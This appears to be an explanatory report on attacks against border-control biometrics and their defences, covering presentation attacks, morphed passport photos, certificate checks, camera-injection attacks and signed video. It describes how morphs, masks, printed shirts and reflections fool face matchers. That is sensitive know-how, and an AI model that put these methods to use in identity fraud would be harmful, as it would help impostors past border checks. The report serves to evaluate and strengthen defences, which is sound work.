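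Testers must calculate the miss rate separately for each kind of attack. Suppose a laboratory tries 90 prints and 10 masks, and the detector catches every print and misses every mask. The pooled miss rate is only 10%, even though masks always work. Many research papers also average APCER and BPCER into a single figure. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), a paper on iris recognition, points out that the 2017 edition of the standard deprecated that average. An average of 5% could mean that the detector misses 5% of attacks and refuses 5% of genuine people, or that it misses 10% of attacks and refuses nobody.

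### Two programs, one door

An impostor must get past the detector and also match the person being impersonated, so the detector's miss rate alone does not give the chance of getting in. A third measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), is the share of impersonation attacks that a recognition system accepts. Many studies calculate it for the matcher alone, so readers need to check whether a detector was running.

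Take 100 attempts with each of two invented masks:

| | Matcher accepts | Detector misses | Attempts that pass both, if the failures are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Mask B | 5 | 80 | 4 |

Mask B fools the detector eight times as often as mask A, but it opens the door less often because it is a poor likeness. The last column is an estimate, and the true number for mask A could be anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on whether the attempts that fool one program also fool the other. A more realistic mask may well fool both, so a careful buyer plans for 10 and asks for a test of the complete system.

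Both the matcher and the detector can wrongly stop genuine travellers, so their errors add up. If the matcher wrongly rejects 20 of 1,000 travellers and the detector wrongly flags 10, up to 30 go to the desk.

### What NIST found

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 programs from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. The attacks were of nine publicly documented types, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST named only the types that several developers detected well, and withheld the rest to avoid helping attackers or encouraging developers to tune their programs to the test.

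The table gives the share of attacks missed by the best and tenth-best programs when each wrongly flagged 1% of genuine faces. Both tasks used the same attack images, but only 27 programs attempted the evasion task.

| Attack | Impersonation task: best | Tenth | Evasion task: best | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 51% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 6% | 83% |
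| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 5% | 68% |
| An undisclosed type ("Type 4") | 13% | 59% | 62% | 90% |

The best programs easily detected prints and silicone masks, but even the best missed about one in eight Type 4 impersonations. A detector picked at random from the market may do far worse than the best ones. The zero miss rate for silicone masks comes from only 207 images. If the true miss rate were 1.4%, a test of that size would still show no misses about one time in twenty.

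Errors rose when NIST zoomed in until the attacker's hands and the edges of the print or tablet were out of view. The programs had evidently been using those clues, so a system that crops the picture to the face before checking it discards useful evidence.

NIST also found two simple ways to improve detection. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate programs worked better than the best single program on every type of impersonation attack. Using video instead of a still picture also helped many programs. At a setting that missed 1% of attacks, one program wrongly flagged 19% of genuine faces in stills and 2% in video, though the comparison included only 79 attack videos.

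### Faces on shirts

Ibsen and colleagues used 1,608 recordings of people wearing 100 different shirts, each printed with a computer-generated face. Face-detection software found the printed face more than 99% of the time. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that two face-matching programs accepted about 99% of such attacks when the printed picture was the reference photograph itself.

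Generic detectors did poorly. The best combination of methods had an error rate of about 12.5% at the setting where it missed attacks and refused genuine people equally often. Because nearly every shirt fooled the matcher, about 12 in 100 attacks would pass both the detector and the matcher. About one genuine traveller in eight would also be refused, which is too many for a busy gate.

The researchers then tried a much simpler method, using one program to find the person and another to find the face, and checking whether the face was at the top of the body. This separated the shirt attacks from the 152 genuine recordings without error.

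That result comes from a bright room with a white wall and one person in view. Conditions are similar in a single-person e-gate lane but not in a crowded corridor. The check also cannot catch a print held in front of the attacker's own face, so it has to supplement the other detectors. Its success still suggests, as NIST's zoomed pictures do, that the detector should examine the whole scene.

### A reflection in front of the camera

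In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) adapted Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage illusion in which glass reflects an image that seems to float. They placed glass between the camera and a face so that the camera recorded a blend of that face and a reflected one. They tested 100 identities against five openly available face matchers.

The table gives the share of video frames that each matcher accepted as someone other than the original person, and the share it accepted as the person in the reflection.

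| Matcher | Accepted at 5% false match rate | As the reflected person | Accepted at 1% false match rate | As the reflected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 13.67% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 7.26% | 7.26% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 5.52% | 5.52% |
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.04% | 0% |

The headline figure of 32.75% overstates the danger to a passport gate. Most of ArcFace's acceptances were for a third person, neither the original face nor the reflected one. That could matter in a gallery search, but an impostor with a stolen passport has to match its owner. Both false match rates tested were also looser than the 0.1% cap on false acceptance in CBP's standard for departure checks. MagFace resisted the attack best, but it also rejected almost 15% of genuine pictures.

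Repeated attempts help an attacker. At the 1% setting, ArcFace accepted at least one frame in 81 of the 100 videos, and AdaFace did so in 22. A gate should therefore limit the number of attempts rather than keep taking pictures until one matches.

The evidence on detectors is weaker. Three detection programs passed about 80% to 96% of the attack frames, but they also passed about 90% to 95% of the frames with no reflection. Those supposedly genuine frames were photographs on a laptop screen, because the experiment used no living subjects. A photograph on a screen is itself a presentation attack, so the detectors were already missing the kind of attack they are meant to catch. The experiment therefore does not show how well a detector that works on screens would cope with the reflection. It also did not include a depth sensor or a guard, who might notice a sheet of glass in the lane.

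### General-purpose AI models as detectors

Detectors trained on one set of attacks often fail on another, so researchers have turned to foundation models, which learn from very large and varied collections of images or text. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests these models on four public datasets that contain mostly prints and screens.

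In a first test, 16 chatbot-style models with no special training each scored pictures between 0 and 1. The best had an average error of 31.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, and several did no better than guessing. These were fairly small open models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, so the result does not show how well the largest models of late 2026 could do.

Training helped mainly on pictures similar to those the models had trained on. The researchers adapted the image-processing parts of 30 models to the task, using one dataset at a time. One of the two models that did best on unfamiliar datasets averaged 0.4% error on new pictures from the dataset it had trained on and 19.8% on the other three. Differences in cameras, lighting and printing between the datasets raised the error about fiftyfold.

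More varied training data narrows the gap. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (November 2026) reports an average error of 3.74% for a detector trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. Training on three datasets instead of one probably explains some of the improvement over the August result. A border authority should test a detector on pictures from its own cameras before relying on it.

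### From the laboratory to the lane

None of these studies tested attacks at a working gate. NIST ran programs on stored pictures of cooperative people facing the camera, and the others used laboratory recordings or public datasets. Such tests compare programs fairly and show which attacks defeat them, but they cannot show how often an officer would step in, whether infrared hardware would have caught the attack, or how many people attempt one.

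Laboratory tests can overstate or understate the risk at a real site. A staffed gate has defences that the laboratory left out, so the risk from a printed shirt may be much lower than a 99% match rate suggests. But a determined attacker can practise and choose the one method that works, so the risk may also be higher than a test's average over many attempts suggests.

eu-LISA's *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a policy brief of March 2026 written with the Commission, Europol and the border agency Frontex, describes three levels of testing. A technology evaluation runs programs on stored data, as NIST did. A scenario evaluation tests the whole system, camera included, in a model of its intended setting. An operational evaluation tests it in actual use, with the real population. Only the last two can give a miss rate for a gate as a whole.

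### Who certifies a detector

Private laboratories do most of the product testing. Biometric Update reported in 2024 that one of them, iBeta, had found a product from Accura Scan compliant with ISO/IEC 30107 at "Level 2". In 2025 Biometric Update relayed an announcement by the vendor FaceTec that another laboratory, BixeLab, had tested FaceTec's product with prints, videos and "Hollywood-quality masks", and that no attack had succeeded.

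Part 3 of the standard explains how to test but sets no pass mark. The levels broadly grade how elaborate the attacks were. A buyer who is told that a product complies should therefore ask which attacks the laboratory tried, how many times, and how many genuine people the product refused at the same setting. Even a product that detects all 100 attacks in a test could have a true miss rate of about 3%.

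eu-LISA sees further problems with relying on such tests. Laboratories usually examine one vendor's product at a time and do not publish their data, so buyers cannot compare products. The vendor is the laboratory's customer, which may create a conflict of interest. Apart from NIST, hardly anyone tests resistance to presentation attacks systematically, and European authorities cannot be sure that NIST will keep publishing its results abroad. Germany's Biometrics Evaluation Centre has tested complete e-gates since 2021, but the national institutes' work is generally not public.

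The brief proposes a shared EU collection of biometric data, followed by a central testing platform. It considers the traveller records that eu-LISA already holds the most practical source, if the law allows their use. That would put pictures collected for border control to a new use, and a collection of genuine travellers' faces would contain few masks or printed shirts. The platform would test only software at first and whole systems in a second stage, so border authorities could not initially use it to check whether their gates stop a mask.

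## How can one passport photograph match two people?

A passport photograph can match two people if it is a morph, an image that blends both their faces. If a passport office accepts one, it issues a genuine passport that either person can use. A border gate can then open for the wrong traveller even when it works as designed. Mask detectors do not help, because the impostor shows the camera their own face.

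### From the application to the gate

The fraud requires two people who look reasonably alike. One of them, whom researchers call the accomplice, has a clean record and applies for a passport in their own name with a picture that blends both their faces. An officer compares the picture with the applicant, sees a fair likeness and approves the application. The state prints the passport and stores the picture on its chip.

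The other person, whom researchers call the criminal, later puts that passport on an e-gate's reader. The gate checks the chip's digital signature, which shows that nobody has changed the picture since the state issued the passport. The live face matches the picture well enough, so the gate opens. Ngan and Grother (2025) call such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a NIST guide for agencies. No part of the passport is fake, so an expert examining its paper, printing and chip will find nothing wrong.

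A morphed passport photograph can match two people because face matchers allow for the differences that age and lighting make to an honest traveller's face. The morph's template lies between the templates of the two people whose faces were blended to make it, often close enough to both to pass.

The blended photograph need not contain equal shares of the two faces. Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office told a workshop that 30% of a person's facial features can be enough for a match, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. The pair can therefore weight the blend towards the applicant, who has to convince a human officer, while keeping enough of the criminal's features for the gate to find a match.

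Morphs can fool human officers too. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Teaching them about morphs beforehand improved the result by only 10%. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde, who presented the study, would rather recruit "super-recognisers", people with a natural talent for matching unfamiliar faces.

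### Known cases

Criminals were using the method before researchers described it. In 2013 the German Federal Police stopped a traveller whose British e-passport photo blended the owner's face with the traveller's own, according to Biometric Update's *Germany to mandate biometric photos for documents*. A year later *The Magic Passport*, by Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni of the University of Bologna, gave the first academic demonstration. In 2018 activists got a photomontage into a passport to show publicly that it could be done, and in 2022 a speaker from Slovenia presented cases from that country at a NIST conference.

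Nobody knows how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother note that the known cases were found during ordinary border and immigration checks, so the count would miss a morph whose user raised no other suspicion. At another NIST conference, 10 of 112 survey respondents reported more than 200 incidents in 2024, and six more reported at least 50. Conference-goers are not a random sample of border agencies, and several may have counted the same cases.

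### How to measure a morph's success

*On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) uses two measures. The nearer match passing rate is the share of morphs that the matcher accepts as a match for the contributor who looks more like the picture, and the farther match passing rate is the share it accepts for the contributor who looks less like it.

Suppose a morph scores 0.52 against one contributor and 0.45 against the other, on a scale where 1 means identical templates. At a threshold of 0.40, both people pass and the morph counts towards both the nearer and the farther rate. At 0.50, only the first person passes and the morph counts only towards the nearer rate. If the matcher compares the morph with each contributor once, the farther rate is also the share of morphs that match both people, which NIST reports as MMPMR.

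The higher threshold stops the fraud only if the criminal is the one who scored 0.45. A criminal who scored 0.52 still gets through, and the accomplice's failure at the gate hardly matters because the accomplice already has the passport. But a blend that favours the criminal looks less like the applicant, so the passport office is more likely to detect the fraud.

The higher threshold rejects more honest travellers. Someone who scores 0.47 against an old photograph passes at 0.40 but fails at 0.50. If 3% of honest travellers score between the two thresholds, a gate with 10,000 honest travellers a day will send 300 more of them to the desk.

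### How good morphs have become

Older morphing methods align two photographs and blend them, which can leave traces around the irises, nostrils or lips. Newer methods generate a face with features of both people. Early generated faces looked cleaner than blended ones but preserved the two identities less well.

Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues largely closed that gap in *Arc2Morph* (2026). They scored their morphs by morphing attack potential, which the 2025 standard ISO/IEC 20059 defines as the share of morphs that match both contributors in at least a certain number of attempts on at least a certain number of systems. A high figure means the same passport would probably work again at another airport with another vendor's gate.

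On FEI Morph v2, a collection based on photographs of 200 people, 98.7% of the new morphs matched both of the people they combined on all three commercial systems tested. For seven older blending methods, the share ranged from 70.2% to 95.9%. The researchers set the systems to a false match rate of 0.1%, the usual reference setting for electronic passports.

On a set of computer-generated faces, the new morphs did worse than two of the older methods: 63.6% of them fooled all three systems, compared with about 74% for the older two. One of the paper's strongest results, near-total success over ten attempts, relied on "live" pictures made by the same face generator, which favours the new method. The new method also beat its rivals in a better test, which used photographs of 60 volunteers, including pictures from working gates. All these figures measure whether matching programs accept a morph,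 and an officer or a morph detector might still notice it.

Buying a more accurate matcher does not solve the problem. Leading programs make far fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs than they did seven years ago, but their vulnerability to morphs has fallen little, if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (2026).

### Setting the threshold with synthetic faces

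An operator can make any matcher harder to fool by raising its threshold. EU rules set an accuracy target for the central matcher of the Entry/Exit System but do not tell countries how to set the threshold for their own comparison of face and passport. Setting that threshold properly requires many pictures of real travellers, which privacy law makes hard to obtain. Apila therefore tested whether computer-generated faces could be used instead.

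Apila compared millions of pairs of different synthetic people and set the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of the pairs exceeded. The threshold was 0.492 for the FLUXSyn-ID collection, 0.640 for Syn-Multi-PIE, and 0.567 for the two combined. Apila then applied these thresholds to 2,175 morphs made from photographs of 102 people, and to genuine pairs of controlled portraits from a third collection.

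| Threshold | Synthetic faces used | Target false match rate | Morphs accepted for the closer contributor | Morphs accepted for the less close contributor | Honest pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.492 | FLUXSyn-ID | 0.1% | 99.7% | 73.4% | 0% |
| 0.567 | Both | 0.1% | 97.2% | 41.6% | 0% |
| 0.597 | Both | 0.05% | 93.7% | 29.9% | 0.08% |
| 0.640 | Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.1% | 83.4% | 13.6% | 0.33% |

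Three of the rows have the same target false match rate, but the share of morphs that match both people varies from 14% to 73%. These rows differ only in the set of artificial faces used to set the threshold. A border authority that picked the wrong set would not notice the mistake from its target rate.

With controlled portraits, even a strict threshold of 0.640 would make the gate turn away only 33 honest travellers in 10,000. With pictures that had varied lighting and expressions, the matcher rejected 14% of honest pairs at 0.567 and 28% at 0.640. Apila expects real border conditions to fall between these extremes. Good lighting and a well-placed camera therefore help against morphs, because they let the operator raise the threshold without sending many honest travellers to the desk.

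The thresholds set on synthetic faces were also all stricter on real faces than intended. The lowest, 0.492, was meant to allow one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but it allowed about seven in a million on the real portraits. An operator who set the threshold on similar real portraits, with the same target, would choose a lower one and accept even more morphs than the first row shows.

The study covers one small matching program and one collection of morphs, so its exact percentages will not apply to a commercial gate. Apila recommends using synthetic faces only for a first setting, then checking it on real pictures and on morphs.

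### Detection from one picture or two

A morph detector looks for signs that a photograph blends two people's faces. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, which is all a passport office has when an application arrives by post or online. It searches for traces of morphing software, such as odd skin texture or irregular edges. A differential detector compares the photograph with a trustworthy picture of the person presenting the document, such as one from a gate camera, and looks for signs that the photograph also contains someone else.

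| | Suspect photograph only | Photograph and live picture |
|---|---|---|
| Typical place | Passport office | Gate or inspection desk |
| What it looks for | Traces of editing | Features that do not belong to the traveller |
| Best detection, according to NIST in August 2025 | Up to 100% for familiar morphing software, well below 40% for unfamiliar software | 72% to 90% |

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) tested programs that try to detect morphs, which are photographs that blend two people's faces. Programs that examined a single image generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. A program from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique, but its miss rate rose by 49% after the testers printed and scanned those morphs. Most of the other programs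 flagged nearly every scanned photograph, genuine or not. This matters because many countries accept paper photographs by post.

Differential detectors, which compare the passport photograph with a live picture, give steadier results but are not yet good enough to control a gate alone. In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST said that a leading one would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of honest travellers. If one of a gate's 10,000 daily travellers carries a morph, the detector will probably catch that person, but it will also stop about 100 honest people. Ngan suggested running detectors behind the scenes for now and investigating flagged cases afterwards. The public ranking in NIST's *FATE MORPH* uses a stricter setting of three false alarms per thousand honest travellers, which would still mean about 30 false alarms a day at that gate.

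Ngan and Grother suggest that a busy gate could offset the extra alarms by making the matcher slightly less strict. But in Apila's results, lowering the threshold from 0.640 to 0.567 tripled the share of morphs that matched the less similar contributor, so the detector would have more morphs to catch.

### A 2026 detector for single pictures

*R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) describes a morph detector that combines a large general-purpose image model with a measurement of fine irregularities in the picture, where blending leaves traces. The detector was trained on one collection of faces and tested on two others. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where it misses morphs and flags genuine pictures equally often, was between 4% and 7% on one test collection and between 15% and 20% on the other. It outperformed nine recent competing methods.

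Those averages do not show how many false alarms a strict setting causes. When the detector missed only 1% of morphs, it wrongly flagged 17% to 18% of genuine photographs in the easier collection and 43% to 56% in the harder one. At the harder collection's rate, a passport office would have to investigate about half its applicants, which is impractical.

Moderate blur also raised the equal error rate on the easier collection from 4% to almost 23%, though light file compression made little difference. Ramachandra did not test printed and scanned photographs. The same seven morphing methods produced the morphs in every collection, so the tests measure how well the detector handles new people and cameras, which is easier than handling new morphing software.

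### Morphing the picture a second time

*Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, August 2026) describes a test that uses the attackers' technique. The test blends the passport photograph with the traveller's live picture and measures how much the similarity score changes.

The program first compares the passport photograph with the live picture, giving a base score. It then makes an even blend of the two and compares that blend with the live picture, giving a second score. The result is the second score minus the base score:

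Δs = s_re − s_base

For an honest traveller, the blend mixes two pictures of the same person, so the score hardly changes. A morphed passport photograph contains only part of the criminal, so blending it with the criminal's live picture adds more of the criminal and raises the score. If the morph in the earlier example was an even mix, the new blend is about three-quarters the contributor who scored 0.45, and that score might rise to 0.70. An honest traveller's score might go from 0.80 to 0.81. The scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.81 are invented, but the researchers found this pattern with two of the three blending methods they tried.

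The method needs no training on known morphs. On the FRLL-Morphs collection, its equal error rate was about 0.1% with a classic blending method, but that collection has only 102 honest comparisons, so a single false alarm would amount to about 1%. FEI Morph v2, with 400 honest comparisons and 56,000 morph comparisons, was a harder test. The table shows average results on it, again with the classic blend.

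| | Live picture of the criminal, as at a gate | Live picture of the accomplice, as at a passport office |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate using the base score alone | 1.7% | 15% |
| Equal error rate using the change in score | 1.2% | 12% |
| Honest people flagged when 1% of morphs slip through | 3.7% | 56% |

The accomplice is harder to expose because the criminal's face made up only 30% of some of these morphs. Such a picture already closely resembles the accomplice, so blending it again changes little. By the same reasoning, a morph weighted towards the criminal should be harder to catch at the gate.

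The base score alone did almost as well at the gate, so the second blend adds only a little. The error rate rose to 4.5% for criminals and 24% for accomplices when Jin and colleagues used blending software that tends to alter the person's identity. They tested only digital images. An honest traveller with an old photograph also starts from a lower base score, so an operator should check that ageing does not produce the same rise as a morph.

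### What an officer can do after an alarm

An officer who receives an alarm can take a new, good-quality picture and compare the three match scores between it, the first live picture and the passport photograph. The two live pictures should match strongly because they were taken on the same day. If the passport is fairly new but its photograph matches both live pictures only weakly, a morph becomes more likely. Ageing, injury or surgery can also cause weak matches, so the scores alone cannot prove that the photograph is a morph.

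Ngan and Grother also recommend looking for moles, scars and ear shapes that appear in one picture but not the other. The most useful check may be to compare fingerprints instead of faces. Some passports hold fingerprints, which offices usually collect in person, and a morph doesn't make the criminal's fingerprints match them. If the Entry/Exit System already has the accomplice's fingerprints on file, comparing them with the criminal's would also expose the criminal.

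A passport office can compare the applicant's photograph with those already on file. An honest renewal should return the applicant's earlier pictures with very high similarity scores. A morph tends to return them with lower scores, or to bring up a second person as well. Many offices already have the search software and would only need to decide which scores deserve a closer look.

### Taking the picture at the passport office

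All these checks are meant to catch a morph that the applicant should never have been able to supply. If an official takes the photograph, or watches a machine take it, the applicant cannot submit a morph. Ngan and Grother count this among the most effective defences. Unattended booths offer less protection because someone could hold up a tablet showing a morph, so they need the presentation attack detection described in the previous section.

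Germany now requires a secure digital route for passport photographs, under a law passed in November 2020 that took effect in May 2025. According to ICAO's *Deployment of live enrollment of facial images in Germany* (2025), a presentation by the German Interior Ministry, the country issues about 14 million identity documents a year through about 11,000 municipalities. The federal government gives them free capture machines and expected to have installed about 9,000 by the end of 2025. If every applicant used one, each machine would handle about six applications per working day. Much of the expense therefore goes to equipping small offices that seldom need a machine.

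Besides the expense, the first machines arrived late and were not good enough, some town halls had no IT staff, and there was no central list of offices. Suppliers complained that the machines had to stay in view of staff, which ruled out many lobbies and waiting rooms. Applicants in countries with few passport offices would face long journeys unless approved photographers or post offices could take the pictures.

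The German system still has gaps. Photographers' associations won a compromise that lets registered photographers take the picture and send it to the authority through a certified cloud service. In August 2025 only about half the pictures came from machines in the offices. The rest came from digital cameras, scans or the cloud, although BSI, the federal IT security office, had announced that scanning would end from May. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* warns that mistakes by officials and dishonest service providers remain possible weak points. A bribed photographer could upload a morph through the approved channel, though the photographer's electronic identity check would leave a record.

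Germany is the clearest example of a country that legally requires passport photos to be captured live. One German supplier reports customers and projects in Sweden, Switzerland, Lithuania and Estonia, but this does not show that those countries require live capture by law. Many countries still have looser rules, and a border gate in Frankfurt has to accept their passports.

Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to take the photographs under supervision, which would spare honest travellers some false alarms. The exemption should depend on the date of issue as well as the country, because a ten-year German passport issued in April 2025, a month before the new rules began, remains valid until 2035.

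## How can anyone tell that a picture really came from the camera?

A passport office that takes the photograph itself knows the picture is genuine, but the border gate that later reads the passport must check that the chip still holds the same picture. The gate must also check that the live picture came from its own camera, and anyone who watches the recording afterwards needs proof that nobody has edited it. Looking at the picture cannot prove any of this. Most of the proof comes from digital signatures, so it depends on how well the signing keys are protected.

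To sign a file, a computer calculates a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. It then uses a secret number, the private key, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make a valid signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular country, company or camera.

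### The signed photograph on the passport chip

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets passport standards. Under ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents Part 12* (2021), each issuing country runs one top-level authority for passport signatures, which certifies document signers. For each passport, a document signer hashes every file on the chip, including the photograph, and signs the list of hashes. The chip stores the signed list and the signer's certificate.

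At the border, the gate works back along this chain:

1. It hashes the files it has read from the chip and compares the results with the signed list.
2. It checks the signature on the list with the document signer's public key.
3. It checks the document signer's certificate against the country's own certificate, which the border authority must already hold.
4. It checks whether the country has revoked the document signer's certificate.

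Step 3 matters most, because anyone can create a key and sign a list with it. Only the country's certificate distinguishes a real document signer from a forger, so the border authority must get that certificate through a channel it trusts. For example, ICAO suggests confirming a downloaded certificate with the issuing country by phone or email.

A valid signature does not show that the chip is the original, because an exact copy also passes all four steps, according to ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents Part 11* (2015). Some countries therefore add a challenge, in which the gate sends the chip a random number and the chip signs it with a private key. That key never leaves the original chip, so a copy lacks it. The challenge is optional, but the face comparison gives some protection without it, since a copied chip carries the original holder's photograph and is useful only to someone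 who resembles that person.

### When a country's certificate is missing

Beer (2025), an adviser at the Swiss federal police, compared three passports that can trigger a warning on an officer's screen. The table shows what the signature check can establish about each.

| Passport | Photograph agrees with the list of hashes | Signature on the list checks out | Signer's certificate leads back to the country |
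|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, but the border authority lacks the country's certificate | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Photograph swapped | No | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph swapped, list rewritten and signed by the forger | Yes | Yes, with the forger's key | No, or unknown if the country's certificate is missing |

Without the country's certificate, the forger's passport gives the same result as the genuine one. Beer adds that border guards' training still focuses on the physical document, so an officer may not know what a warning about the chip means.

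ICAO runs a directory through which countries share these certificates. The directory had 110 participants in June 2026 (ICAO, 2026), compared with 193 ICAO member states. Countries outside it can exchange certificates directly, but that takes time.

When a country's certificate is missing, ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool Domestic Policy Operational Procedures* suggests that the system could skip the signature check, send the chip its challenge, and have an officer compare the chip with the printed page. The challenge is then weak evidence, because the public key used to check the chip's answer is itself one of the signed files, and a forger who signs the whole chip can put in their own key. The officer therefore has to decide by examining the document, which is a good reason to keep such passports out of automatic gates.

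A failed check does not by itself invalidate a passport under ICAO's rules, partly because genuine passports fail too. According to a 2017 presentation on ICAO's website, 55 of the 112 countries whose e-passports turned up at one border had defects in their data or signature files. The affected passports made up about 34% of all e-passports presented there. For example, some chips held a file whose hash was missing from the signed list.

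Problems with certificates can also make genuine passports fail. If a country revokes a document signer's certificate because of fraud, up to 150,000 passports may stop passing, though probably only a few of them are fraudulent. An expired signature on the list of country certificates can also make the checks fail, according to Biometric Update's *What to do if certificates for passive authentication fail*. A broken chip prevents any check, and few organisations record whether the damage looked deliberate, according to Biometric Update's *When digital identity fails*.

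The United States was slow to use the signatures. Biometric Update's *ePassport digital signatures still can't be verified by CBP* reported that the congressional audit office found in 2010 that border officers could read the chips in US passports but could not authenticate the data. CBP began checking signatures in June 2022. *Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security*, from the office of Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked for the change in 2018, reports that the system had validated more than 3 million passports and contributed to 12 arrests, or about one arrest per 250,000 passports. This rate does not measure how many forgers stayed away or got through, and the system could not yet check passports from Andorra.

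### Between the lens and the matcher

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false images into the system. The attacker might use software that imitates a camera, which is mainly a danger when people prove their identity from home on their own phones. At a border gate, the attacker would have to get access to the cable, the computer or the network, so a dishonest technician is a more likely culprit than a traveller.

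Better detection of masks and screens makes injection more attractive to attackers. Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs said in a talk that detectors easily spot a fake shown on a screen, so attackers look for a way around the camera (Biometric Update, *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*).

A detector that examines only the images may miss the attack, because an injected recording of a real face contains no paper grain, screen pixels or mask edges. A recording of the right person walking through the same gate last week shows a living person in the right light. Asking the traveller to turn their head defeats a simple recording, but software that animates a face can follow the instruction. The system therefore also has to check where the images came from, using several protections together:

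- **A device identity key.** The camera keeps a private key in a protected chip. When the camera connects, the server sends a random number for it to sign and checks the answer against the cameras it has enrolled. A laptop plugged into the same cable cannot give a valid answer.
- **Secure start-up.** An intruder who replaces the camera's software could have the protected chip approve false pictures. To prevent this, a small program built into the hardware checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it. This does not stop someone who breaks into a camera that is already running.
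- **An encrypted link.** Besides encrypting the pictures, the link needs an integrity check, which exposes changes, and a counter in each message, which exposes old pictures that someone sends again.

Encryption protects pictures only from the point where it is applied. If a simple camera sends unencrypted video along a cable to a computer that encrypts it, an attacker can still inject images into the cable. The camera should therefore encrypt the pictures inside its own housing, and the housing should raise an alarm when someone opens it.

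### Standards for testing injection

Laboratories test mask detection under ISO/IEC 30107-3, but ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* explains that this standard does not cover injection. The European standards body CEN approved CEN/TS 18099 in October 2024 to address the gap. According to CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the specification is provisional for an initial three years. After two years, CEN's members consider whether to make it a full European Standard.

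The specification separates the method of attack from the instrument, according to NHIMG's *CEN/TS 18099 exposes the biometric injection validation gap*. The method is the route into the system, such as a fake camera or altered network traffic, and the instrument is the false content, such as a generated face. The distinction is useful because a product may block a generated face on one route but accept it on another. The laboratory also tests whether the product still accepts legitimate users.

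The injection attack test leaves two large gaps. The latest edition of the specification does not cover presentation attacks or the evaluation of cryptographic components, according to the Swedish standards body's listing, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (SIS, 2026). A laboratory following it would therefore not examine the chip that protects the camera's identity key, so a buyer needs a separate security evaluation of the hardware. Biometric Update describes the specification as covering remote identity proofing, so a border authority should check that the test plan includes the cables and computers of a real gate.

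An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is to follow, with the European text as its starting point. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that ISO gave the work to a joint group of biometrics and information-security experts. The group circulated its first working draft in April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

### How a camera signs video

A guard or investigator watching a recording needs to know whether anyone has changed it since the camera made it. ONVIF, an industry body that writes standards for network cameras, published a method for this in December 2024 and has revised it since. Under the *Media Signing Specification* (2026), the camera signs short groups of frames. Compressed video stores the first frame of each group as a full picture and the others mostly as changes from it, so the camera links the hash of every later frame to that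 of the first.

In a simplified example, four frames have the hashes 27, 52, 64 and 15 (real hashes are far longer). The camera combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 3, adding the second and keeping the last two digits. It puts 27 first in a list and combines 27 with each of the other hashes to get the remaining entries, 33, 45 and 96. It then combines the entries in order: 27 and 33 give 14, 14 and 45 give 87, and 87 and 96 give 57. The camera signs a record containing the list and the group value 57.

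Later, a video player repeats the calculation on the frames it has received.

| What happened to the video | List the player calculates | Group value | What the player learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27, 33, 45, 96 | 57 | The group is intact |
| Someone replaced frame 3 | 27, 33, 51, 96 | 75 | Frame 3 is wrong |
| Someone cut frame 3 | 27, 33, 96 | 38 | Frame 3 is missing |
| Someone swapped frames 2 and 3 | 27, 45, 33, 96 | 29 | The order is wrong |
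| Someone replaced frame 1 | 30, 42, 54, 05 | 55 | Every frame fails |

A forger could recalculate the list to fit the altered video but could not sign the new record without the camera's private key.

Checking signatures alone doesn't detect a replayed loop, because every group of frames in the loop has a genuine signature. The signed record also holds a running counter, the start and end times, and the hash of the previous group's first frame. If someone copies group 5 over groups 6 and 7, the counter reads 5, 5, 5 and the times repeat. Each copy also contains the hash from group 4, although the group before it is now group 5.

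### Gaps in the signed recording

A deliberate cut inside a group looks the same as a network fault. The player reports both as authentic video with parts missing, so an investigator has to ask why the frames are gone. Cameras can also save bandwidth by leaving out the list and signing only the group value, but then the player cannot identify which frame is wrong.

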